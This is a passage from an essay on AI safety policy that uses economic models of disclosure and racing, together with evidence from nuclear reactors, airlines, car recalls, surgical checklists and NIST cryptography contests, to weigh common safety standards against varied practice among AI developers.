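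x = 100 × √(1 − t) / (1 + √(1 − t)).

| Share of developers that ran the test | Score below which a tested developer stays silent |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 99% | 9 |
| 100% | 0 |

Even when 99% of developers have run the test, those with the worst 9% of scores can hide among the few that haven't.

This is a reason to adopt a common measurement procedure. If a regulator makes every developer run the same test, and an outside body confirms that they did, readers will know that a developer with no published score is withholding one, so developers may publish their scores even when they don't have to. When each developer designs its own tests, a missing score may only mean that the developer never ran the test. A developer could run ten tests and publish the three it passed, and readers wouldn't know about the other seven. Unravelling also requires scores that readers can believe,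 which a developer can't easily provide if it grades its own tests.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders with private information chose whether to disclose it to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much when they didn't get repeated feedback.

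In the test-score example, suppose every developer has run the test but half of the audience takes silence to mean an average score of 50. If a developer's standing depends on the average opinion of its audience, developers who score below 33 now do better by staying silent. So a duty to test may not be enough to make developers disclose bad results, even when everyone knows about the duty.

The condition about feedback matters here because a company that buys access to an AI model seldom finds out what its supplier decided not to publish, so it has little chance to learn from experience to be suspicious. Regulators and competitors' engineers are probably harder to fool than people playing a simple game, because they read such documents for a living.

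### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring firms to disclose risks can leave them with less to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that don't know how dangerous their products are and can pay to find out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's product is equally likely to be safe or risky. The firm earns 100 if customers know the product is safe, 20 if they know it is risky, and 50 if they know nobody has tested it. If the firm must disclose its test results, it earns 60 on average by testing, 10 more than it earns without testing. It therefore tests only if the test costs less than 10.

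When disclosure is voluntary, the firm can keep a bad result to itself. Customers are wary of silent firms, so suppose a silent firm earns 40. A firm that tests earns 100 half the time and 40 the other half, or 70 on average, which is 30 more than if it stayed silent without testing. If the test costs 20, the firm runs it when disclosure is voluntary but not when it is compulsory.

Compulsory disclosure also raises customers' opinion of a firm with an untested product. Customers who trust the rule conclude that a silent firm has not tested, since it would otherwise have had to publish the results. In the example, they value its product at 50, up from 40. Anthony Kronman raised the general worry informally in 1978, when he suggested that people acquire less information if they must disclose it. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite modelled testing and disclosure in 1985 for the case where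 a test costs nothing.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either compulsory or voluntary disclosure of risks can be better for society. Compulsory disclosure is clearly better for any given amount of information. But firms produce more information when disclosure is voluntary, so customers get more good news that helps them choose, and sometimes this outweighs the bad news that firms suppress. The result is essentially the same when firms are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, where firms pay for all harm however careful they were, the two rules are equally good, because customers who are always compensated don't need to know the risk. This would probably not hold for the severe risks in AI developers' safety frameworks, since the damage could exceed anything a developer could pay.

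Polinsky and Shavell assume that every firm has a different product and that each product's risk is independent of the others. Both assumptions fit AI developers badly. They chose them because otherwise each firm would have to consider what its disclosures revealed about its competitors' products. But news of a failed safeguard at one AI developer is useful to the others largely because they use similar safeguards. So the model leaves out most of the value of bad news for safety learning, and it makes voluntary disclosure look better for this purpose than it would be.

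The basic model's other assumption, which works in the opposite direction, is that a firm that discovers a danger can adjust its price and choose whether to publish, but can't make the product safer. An AI developer can often fix a flaw once it has found it. More private testing would then make its own models safer even if it published nothing, but other developers whose models had the same flaw would remain exposed.

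Polinsky and Shavell say a duty to test would solve the problem if the government could regulate testing perfectly, because disclosure could then be compulsory without discouraging anyone from testing. In practice, regulators know too little to specify everything a firm should look for. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they needn't test for longer or check whether the smoke is poisonous.

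A rule for AI could have the same gaps. If it required developers to test on one simulated company network with a fixed number of attempts, and to publish everything they found, they would have a reason not to try a longer run. The regulator could limit compulsory publication to the required test and treat the results of additional tests leniently. Developers would then still have a reason to run more tests, though other developers might not learn about everything they found. Alternatively, an outside body could run the additional tests, so that a developer could not avoid a bad result by choosing not to run them.

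### What rivals learn about each other

The 6 in the reporting condition stood for what a developer loses when competitors learn from its report. Arguably, the public can also lose when competitors learn too much. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

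The level of safety teams choose also depends on how much they mind losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity and assume it is the same for every team. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They derived the chance of disaster for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following results.

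| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. When capabilities are public, the leader knows how far ahead it is, and its safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Two teams are most dangerous when they are closely matched and know it. In the second row, where enmity is lower and cutting corners matters more than skill, full openness is safer than each team knowing only its own strength. So secrecy isn't always safer even within the model, and Armstrong and colleagues add that it can hinder the trust teams need to reach agreements.

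The model concerns knowledge of capability, so it gives no reason against sharing what developers know about safety, and it can be used to argue for such sharing. If the teams exchange safeguards that halve how much each unit of safety slows them down, the effect in the formulas is the same as doubling the maximum capability. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, raising the maximum from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

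Many failure reports contain both kinds of information. A developer that reports how its model got through a simulated company network also tells competitors how good the model is at hacking. A body that collected reports in confidence could publish how the safeguard failed and leave out the model's hacking score, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether the lesson was sound.

The race is also much simpler than the real one. It has a single finish line and a single possible disaster, so no team can learn from one release before making the next, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months and see what goes wrong. In the model, safety only slows a team down. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. To the extent that customers refuse to use unreliable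 AI, developers gain less by skimping on safety than they do in the model, although this doesn't help much with dangers that customers never notice.

### When a weak floor lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a regulator's modest common safety floor can do harm even though anyone can exceed it, but only under particular conditions. The paper models two companies in a supply chain. A generalist builds an AI model and makes it safe to some degree, and a specialist then adapts it for a field such as medicine and can make it safer. The companies share revenue, which is proportional to the product's final safety, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

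Suppose the generalist and the specialist split the revenue equally, and revenue is 1 per unit of safety. Each adds 0.25, so the product ends up with a safety of 0.5. Each company earns half of 0.5 and pays 0.25², which leaves it with 0.1875. Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety of at least 0.49. The generalist does nothing and lets the specialist reach 0.49 alone, so it earns 0.245 at no cost. The specialist also earns 0.245 but pays 0.49², or about 0.240, so it makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The regulation has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

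That is a small drop, but a lower floor can reduce safety more. The generalist prefers to do nothing when half of the floor is worth more to it than 0.1875, that is, when the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.38. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one of 0.5 or above can't lower safety.

Laufer and colleagues proved that every game of this type has some weak floor that backfires, if the floor applies only to the specialist, both companies get a share of the revenue, and costs rise with the square of the improvement. They expect nearly the same proof to work for costs that rise more steeply. They also numerically solved almost 50,000 versions in which companies invest in both performance and safety. The effect appeared again when the floor was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

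Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies couldn't have reached this outcome by private agreement, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

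The paper's title is broader than its result. A frontier developer such as Anthropic is a generalist in this model, and a safety floor that binds generalists isn't the kind that backfires. The model also has no competing generalists, so it isn't evidence that a weak standard shared by rivals would make them less safe. The result is a reason not to regulate only the hospitals, banks and software firms that build on a developer's AI model, because the developer may then leave safety work to them. The paper also assumes that the regulator knows exactly how safe each product is and that developers have no failures to hide. If failures could be hidden, the generalist could claim to meet its own floor without doing so, and the benefit of regulating both companies would depend on independent verification.

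### Promises with penalties

Researchers have also used models to study whether developers should choose which rules bind them. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) simulated a population of 100 players who race in pairs for a large prize. A player can take precautions at every step or at none. Precautions cost money and slow the player down, but skipping them may lead to a disaster that wipes out the player's gains. Over time, players copy those who do well.

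With a speed advantage of 1.5, races fall into three kinds, depending on the risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 78%, players take precautions without rules. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off with precautions but players skip them, so regulation could help here. Below 33%, the group does better by skipping them. Penalising every unsafe player can therefore do harm in low-risk races, and a regulator can't easily avoid this when it doesn't know how risky a new technology is.

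Han and colleagues instead let players promise each other to be safe, and penalize only those who break the promise. Players can refuse to promise, but those who do promise take precautions only when racing others who have also promised, so refusing doesn't give anyone an easy win. In low-risk races, the players who refuse take over. In medium-risk races, precautions become more common than with penalties alone. This holds whether the other player or an outside institution imposes the penalty, but it depends on the penalty being effective. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some players who promise safety and then ignore it survive.

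The 33% limit should not reassure anyone about AI, because it is so high only because a disaster in this model harms nobody but the player who caused it. If a disaster also did damage to outsiders equal to the prize, skipping precautions would benefit society only if the risk were below about 17%, leaving aside the small payments that players receive at each step. If the damage were ten times the prize, the limit would be about 3%. The dangers in developers' safety frameworks could do far more damage than that, which leaves almost no range in which a general rule would be too strict. Han and colleagues' argument is more convincing for ordinary product risks, where a mistake mainly harms the company that made it.

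Their players also always find out when someone breaks a promise. A developer's published safety framework is a similar promise, but outsiders often can't see whether the company keeps it. Penalties for broken promises then become part of R, but only for developers that made promises. The company with the most ambitious framework has the most to admit, while one that promised little can have the same failure without having to explain it. Over time, this could lead developers to write vague frameworks. A shared minimum standard limits how vague those frameworks can be.

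Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, added a chance of discovery, similar to q, to the same race. A player caught skipping precautions loses its product income for that step but can still win the prize. In a short race of 100 steps, the prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a step and product income at most 4, so even certain discovery would barely change what a player does. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so a player who is caught loses nearly all of its payoff for that step. A developer that believes it will soon win a decisive lead may likewise give little weight to S, because it expects to have won before any hidden failure comes out.

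Cimpeanu and colleagues focused on who competes with whom. When a few players had many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour fell in almost all conditions, and they suggest that a regulator could influence a whole population by targeting a small minority. There was no such benefit when everyone competed with everyone, or when each player had the same small number of neighbours. The leading AI developers are few and nearly all compete with each other, so they look more like the fully connected group, where regulation was still needed.

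## Uniform and varied practice in reactors, airlines, cars and hospitals

In the 1970s and 1980s, one state-owned company, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered France's reactors in long series of nearly identical units, while dozens of electricity companies in the United States bought theirs from several manufacturers, often with changes for each site. Both countries relied mainly on light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core, so their fleets allow an unusually close comparison of uniform and varied designs.

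*The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing* (Lester and McCabe, 1993) compared how well nuclear plants in the United States and France ran as their operators gained experience. Experience improved performance in both countries, but the size of the improvement depended strongly on the structure of the industry. American performance suffered considerably, partly because the country had several types of reactor and partly because its many small owners seldom had more than one reactor at a site. French plants benefited from a highly standardised design and from sites with several reactors.

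Operators of a uniform fleet would learn about faults faster. If 50 identical reactors share a fault that appears about once in every 100 years of a reactor's operation, it will appear somewhere in the fleet about every two years, and the operators of the other 49 can then check for it. If the 50 reactors are split evenly among five designs, each with its own such fault, any one design's fault will appear only about every ten years.

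A nuclear plant's reliability is only a partial guide to its safety. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) studied unplanned outages at American plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most such outages begin with an unplanned emergency shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. A plant with fewer unplanned outages is therefore probably safer in that respect, but it can still run smoothly for years with a flaw that nobody has looked for.

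The bigger weakness is that France differed from the United States in several ways at once. It had one design, several reactors per site and a single owner, which could order every plant to copy what one plant had learned. An American company that discovered something useful had to persuade other companies to adopt it. Some of the French advantage may therefore come from common ownership, which AI developers would not gain by adopting a common standard.

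### What a uniform design can cost

*Standardization, diversity and learning* (David and Rothwell, 1996) examines the trade-off between settling on one design, which lets operators build up experience with it, and keeping several, which shows which one is best. A hypothetical country planning ten reactors illustrates the trade-off. Each design independently has an even chance of being good, which makes each reactor worth 100, or mediocre, which makes each worth 80, and nobody can tell which until a reactor of that design is running. The country can expect a total value of 900 if it commits to one design at the start, or 940 if it builds one reactor of each of two designs, waits to see which is better, and uses that design for the other eight.

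The extra 40 has to cover the cost of training staff and stocking parts for a second design, and the country gets it only if it waits until some reactors are running before ordering the rest. If it orders five of each before any of them is running, it can expect 900, the same as with one design, and the second design only adds cost. American companies ordered much of their fleet in the late 1960s and early 1970s, before large reactors had run for long, so they paid for variety but could make little use of it when choosing what to buy.

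A uniform fleet can also develop the same defect everywhere. In late 2021, EDF found cracks in pipes of the emergency cooling system at Civaux 1, one of its four largest reactors. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical strain and water chemistry together crack the metal. EDF had not expected it in those pipes. All four reactors share a design, and EDF had all four offline before the end of the year. It then found similar cracks at a reactor of an earlier series. At one point in 2022, it had 12 of its 56 reactors shut for corrosion checks or repairs. French nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, though maintenance postponed during the pandemic also contributed.

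This was a correlated failure in both the pipes and their inspections. EDF's ultrasonic checks looked for a different kind of damage, caused by repeated heating and cooling, and were poor at identifying stress corrosion, so adding more reactors to the same inspection programme would not have helped. The company had to cut out sections of pipe to examine them and develop a better ultrasonic method.

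Differences within EDF's fleet limited the damage, however. EDF traced the cracks largely to the layout of the pipes in its newer reactors and judged 16 of those reactors most at risk. The 32 reactors of its oldest and most numerous series, which have a different layout, were much less affected. Uniformity made the repairs easier, because once EDF understood the problem in one reactor, it knew where to look in the others and could repeat the fix.

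No pipe broke, and the harm was mostly lost electricity, but the episode weakens the comparison of the two fleets. Lester and McCabe published their estimate almost three decades before the cracks were found, so it includes the yearly benefits of a standard design but not this harm. Any comparison that ends before a rare shared defect appears will make uniformity look better than it is.

### Airlines whose accidents had different causes

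Even when everyone follows the same rules, organizations can learn from variety in what goes wrong. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) asked whether airlines learn more from accidents with many different causes or from repeated accidents with similar ones. Their data covered 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American commercial airlines between 1983 and 1997. Accidents involved death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while incidents were lesser events that affected or could have affected safety, including near misses.

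Two people read the federal investigators' reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured how varied an airline's causes had been with the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose causes all fall into one category scores 0. With four categories in equal shares, it scores 1.39, and with sixteen, 2.77. They combined each airline's scores for the previous three years, giving older years less weight, and compared the result with its rate of accidents and incidents in the current year. They adjusted for the airline's size, age and profits, for the number and severity of its earlier events, and for the experience of the whole industry.

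Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes went on to have fewer of both. The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's events lowered the expected rate by about 1.66, and the same increase within single events lowered it by about 0.88. Repetition helped only with single-cause accidents, which led to fewer single-cause accidents of the same type.

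An airline executive described how this can work. Within a year, one of the company's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to refit covers on the engines, which then lost oil in flight. Each looked like a careless mistake, but when the airline considered them together, it noticed that everyone was hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time. The wider results fit this example. Airlines whose earlier mishaps had more varied causes later had fewer errors by pilots, cabin crew, ground crew and maintenance staff, but no fewer by passengers or air traffic controllers.

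Most of the benefit went to specialist airlines, those with few types of aircraft. The major carriers, which had the most mixed fleets, didn't learn from the variety of their own accidents. Accident and incident rates at mixed-fleet airlines fell instead as the whole industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that a complex organisation already has more varied information than it can use, while a simple one can learn a lot from a complicated accident. This gives some support to combining uniform equipment with careful study of different kinds of failure. But the specialists, many of which were small, were also less safe and so had more to learn. They had 7.42 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 2.82 for the other airlines.

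The finding is about varied causes of accidents, not varied methods of preventing them. All these airlines flew under the same federal regulator, so the study can't show whether they would have learned more under different rules. Airlines with more events also had more varied causes, with a correlation of 0.82, so it is hard to separate the effects of variety and number, although the models include both. Haunschild and Sullivan also acknowledge that the fall in pilot errors could partly reflect investigators becoming less willing to blame pilots.

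### Voluntary and forced recalls of cars

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined whether carmakers learn more from voluntary recalls or from those they are ordered to make. It covered every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. A company that acts on its own initiative may be more committed to finding the cause, while one that acts under orders may do the minimum and defend itself. But an outside order may also jolt a complacent company into action.

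Carmakers had fewer forced recalls later if their earlier recalls had been voluntary. Haunschild and Rhee attribute this at least partly to companies learning less deeply from forced recalls. The effect differed between companies with narrow and broad product ranges.

This is weaker evidence against imposing safety practices than it seems, partly because the line between voluntary and forced recalls is blurred. Edmunds' *How NHTSA Gets Cars Recalled* explains that most recalls are officially voluntary, but that many follow a decision by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator, to investigate complaints. A carmaker that recalls a model during an investigation is acting under pressure from the regulator, even if it has not been ordered to do so.

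Government-initiated and manufacturer-initiated recalls also involve different faults and companies. Rupp and Taylor (2002), in *Who initiates recalls and who cares*, studied the six largest carmakers between 1980 and 1998. The government tended to initiate larger and less hazardous recalls, involving older models and financially weak firms, while manufacturers were more likely to initiate cheap ones. A company short of money might delay a recall until the regulator insists and also cut back on quality control. It would then have more forced recalls later, even if being forced had no effect on its ability to learn.

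Forced recalls are also an ambiguous outcome to measure, because they can become rarer when a company builds better cars or when it learns to act before the regulator does. Acting earlier is a real improvement, since drivers hear about the defect sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* (2017) describes the research on whether companies learn from recalls as mixed, with earlier recalls followed by fewer later ones in some results and by more in others.

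Carmakers also don't always recall cars promptly when they can choose the timing. In *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, Roddel describes research at the University of Notre Dame in which one company's recall set off a cluster of recalls by its competitors. The companies timed their announcements, consciously or not, to limit the damage to their share prices, and drivers waited unnecessarily. This fits the earlier example in which a developer loses most when it reports alone. A rule about when to announce recalls could shorten the wait without restricting how companies build cars.

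Reputation doesn't motivate all companies equally. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors*, studied car recalls in the American market from 1975 to 1999 and found that carmakers with a middling reputation for quality were the least successful at reducing defects. The others had a good reputation to protect or a bad one to repair. If AI developers are similar, voluntary learning may be weakest among companies with middling reputations, and a minimum requirement would do the most good there.

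### The surgical checklist, before and after it became general

In surgery, a promising practice, the World Health Organization's checklist, spread from a small group of hospitals to a whole health system. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, for example, and count instruments and sponges. The organisation encouraged hospitals to adapt the list to local practice, so the standard is a common core that each hospital can add to.

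*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including Tanzania and the United States. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes during the same months and the staff's knowledge that researchers were watching could have contributed to the improvement.

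Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and almost all of them adopted one. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 operations.

| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
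|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals (Haynes) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario (Urbach) | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without the team stopping to talk. Leape also thought three months was too short for surgical teams to change how they work. If he was right, Ontario's nearly perfect compliance figures showed very little about whether the practice itself had spread.

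Other critics said that the study was too small to detect a realistic benefit, and they were partly right. With about 108,000 operations in each period and a death rate of 0.71%, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the periods by about 0.036 percentage points. A study of that size can reliably detect a fall of about 0.1 points, or a seventh of all deaths. It would almost certainly have detected a drop similar to the near-halving at the eight hospitals, but it would miss a 10% reduction about half the time. The confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The Ontario results therefore rule out a benefit as large as the first study's, but not a smaller one that would still save many lives.

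Later studies found benefits where hospitals put more effort into introducing the checklist. Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a trial in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using it in random order. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Deaths also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme of training and support. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. As with voluntary recalls, though, hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better run anyway. The Norwegian trial avoids this problem through random assignment, so it is better evidence that a standard procedure can work when people follow it properly.

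### From many firms to a few AI developers

Of the four comparisons, only the one between reactor fleets tests the effect of using different methods. The recalls and the Ontario checklist concern the effect of ordering a safety measure, which in both cases is hard to separate from the effect of who received the order or how well they carried it out. The airline study compares what companies operating under roughly the same rules learn from different failures.

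The main benefit of the French fleet depended on hardware that changed little for decades, so a lesson from one reactor stayed useful at the others for years. AI models change within months, so pooled experience loses value much faster, which weakens this part of the case for uniformity. The risk of a correlated failure remains, because it doesn't depend on long-lived equipment. Developers can also change a safeguard far more cheaply than a utility can change a reactor, so they are better placed to try several and settle on one after seeing the results.

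The airline statistics can't be applied directly to AI developers because they rest on hundreds of companies and on events up to three years old. But comparing unlike failures doesn't require hundreds of companies. The executive's airline learned something important from two accidents about pressure to leave on time, a kind of cause that can persist even when the aircraft change. An AI company could similarly find that pressure to meet a release date led to both a skipped evaluation and a badly configured monitor, even if the two failures involved different models.

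The hospital evidence is more useful than the evidence from cars for judging the effects of compulsory safeguards, because it includes a randomised trial and measures harm to patients. It suggests that a regulator who requires a safeguard should check how developers use it and what it prevents, since reports that they have installed it may be as uninformative as Ontario's compliance figures. These checks could be quicker than in surgery for common failures, such as a filter letting through requests it should block, because a large developer handles more requests in a day than Ontario's surgeons perform operations in a year. For a rare catastrophe, a few developers could follow the same rule for years without producing enough cases to show whether it works.

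## How cryptographers choose one standard through public contests

A cipher that nobody has broken may be strong, or it may never have attracted a capable attacker. Cryptographers therefore can't infer much from a clean record, just as regulators can't when catastrophes are rare. Since the late 1990s, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed this problem by holding public contests. Teams submit competing designs, anyone may try to break them over several years, and NIST then standardizes one or a few of the surviving designs.

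### The Advanced Encryption Standard

DES, the American standard cipher of the 1990s, had a key short enough for a purpose-built machine to guess. IBM had designed it in the 1970s with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), and because neither explained all the design choices, many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

NIST wanted to avoid that suspicion with the replacement. Its September 1997 call required the new cipher to encrypt 128-bit blocks with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, but left the internal design to each team. Teams had to publish their whole design, analyse how well it resisted known attacks, and give up royalties if they won.

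NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15 of them in August 1998. One was Magenta, from Deutsche Telekom. Cryptographers, including some who had designed the rival entries Serpent and Twofish, found an attack on Magenta at the conference where its designers presented it. A contestant who breaks a rival's cipher improves her own chances and gets a publication. An AI developer usually looks for failures in its own safeguards and has something to lose by reporting them.

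In August 1999, NIST narrowed the candidates to five finalists. Nobody had broken any of them, so the judges needed another way to compare their security. Ciphers of this kind repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Rijndael, a Belgian entry, used ten rounds with its shortest key, and by 2000 researchers had found attacks on seven-round versions, none of them remotely practical. Serpent seemed to have a wider margin but ran more slowly in software. NIST judged all five secure enough and chose Rijndael in October 2000 for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

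Cryptographers learn from attacks on weakened versions of a cipher, as people do from near misses, without anyone coming to harm. Researchers kept finding such attacks after the contest ended. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on seven-round AES that one of the company's models made 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its type. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and does not break the full ten-round version.

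### The post-quantum contest

Large quantum computers, if built, could break most of the methods now used to exchange keys and sign documents. According to Canada's Cyber Centre, NIST launched a contest in 2016 to find replacements, which produced the standards FIPS 203, 204 and 205.

| Stage | AES | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 21 | 82 |
| Accepted for the first round | 15 | 69 |
| Second round | (none) | 26 |
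| Finalists | 5 | 7, plus 8 alternates |
| Chosen | 1 | 4 in 2022, a fifth in 2025 |
| First standard published | 2001 | 2024 |

NIST wanted several winners this time, partly because a breakthrough against one kind of mathematics could defeat every design built on it. One such breakthrough came late in the process.

In February 2022, Ward Beullens of IBM Research published an attack on Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 that was one of three signature finalists in NIST's contest. For the smallest keys of the second-round version, he could recover the secret key on an ordinary laptop in an average of 53 hours. NIST announced its choices five months later and did not select Rainbow.

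SIKE lasted slightly longer. In early July 2022, NIST kept it for a fourth round as a possible later standard. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke its smallest proposed keys in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem about the geometry of curves that SIKE's designers had not thought to apply, although cryptographers had been studying the method behind SIKE for eleven years. Neither attack needed a quantum computer, although both schemes were meant to withstand one.

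At least two of the 15 designs in the third round failed completely after passing two rounds of expert review. If NIST had standardised a single scheme in 2020, it could have picked an insecure one with everyone's approval. Few people relied on either design, so the breaks did almost no damage.

The same thing happened in NIST's follow-up contest for more signature schemes. HAWK had survived two rounds when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. On a small version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long, which would have removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the attack on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK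 the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

### A standard that ignored its critics

Cryptographic software needs random numbers to make keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard containing four random number generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. NIST had not held a contest to choose it. Cryptographers had already pointed out that its output was slightly biased, and it was far slower than the other three.

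In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the generator had a worse problem. It relies on two fixed points on a curve, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that relates one to the other. With that number and about 32 bytes of output, an eavesdropper could predict everything the generator produced next. The NSA had supplied the points, and nobody outside the agency could check how it had picked them.

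NIST left the generator in the standard for six more years. It didn't advise against using the generator until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggesting that the NSA had planted the weakness. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied knowingly building in a back door. In 2015, Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers worked out that intruders had replaced one of the generator's points with their own.

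This process was only partly closed, since NIST published the design and the objections were public too. But critics had no rival entry to promote, and NIST didn't have to drop a design whose sponsor couldn't answer a serious objection. In the contests, a comparable objection would probably have eliminated a candidate, because NIST had others to choose from. A body that writes an AI safety standard and invites comments on the draft would be as open as NIST was in 2006, but it would also lack competing proposals.

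### The attack disclosed in November 2026

Two of the post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem to become extremely hard as the number of dimensions grows. Both standards use *module lattices*, which have extra algebraic structure. This structure makes the schemes more efficient, but attackers may also be able to exploit it.

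The designers of ML-KEM, then called Kyber, knew this and noted that the best known attacks did not use the structure. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, a persistent critic of NIST's choice, quoted that statement in a June 2026 post on the cr.yp.to blog about ways an attacker might approach ML-KEM. Five months later, Anthropic had an attack that used the structure, at least in theory.

Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, all based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main one gives a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a newly formed group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives its running time as roughly

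n^(O(log n)),

where n is the size of each structured block in the lattice and the number of blocks, k, stays fixed. This grows much more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring all constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2⁶⁴ for n = 256 and 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,024, while 2ⁿ goes from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴.

Those figures show only how the number of operations grows. The real exponent also contains an enormous factor that depends on k. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need far fewer operations, and even those are far more than anyone can carry out. The two standards also increase security by adding blocks while keeping n fixed at 256, so their more secure versions don't have the larger n that would give the new algorithm its advantage.

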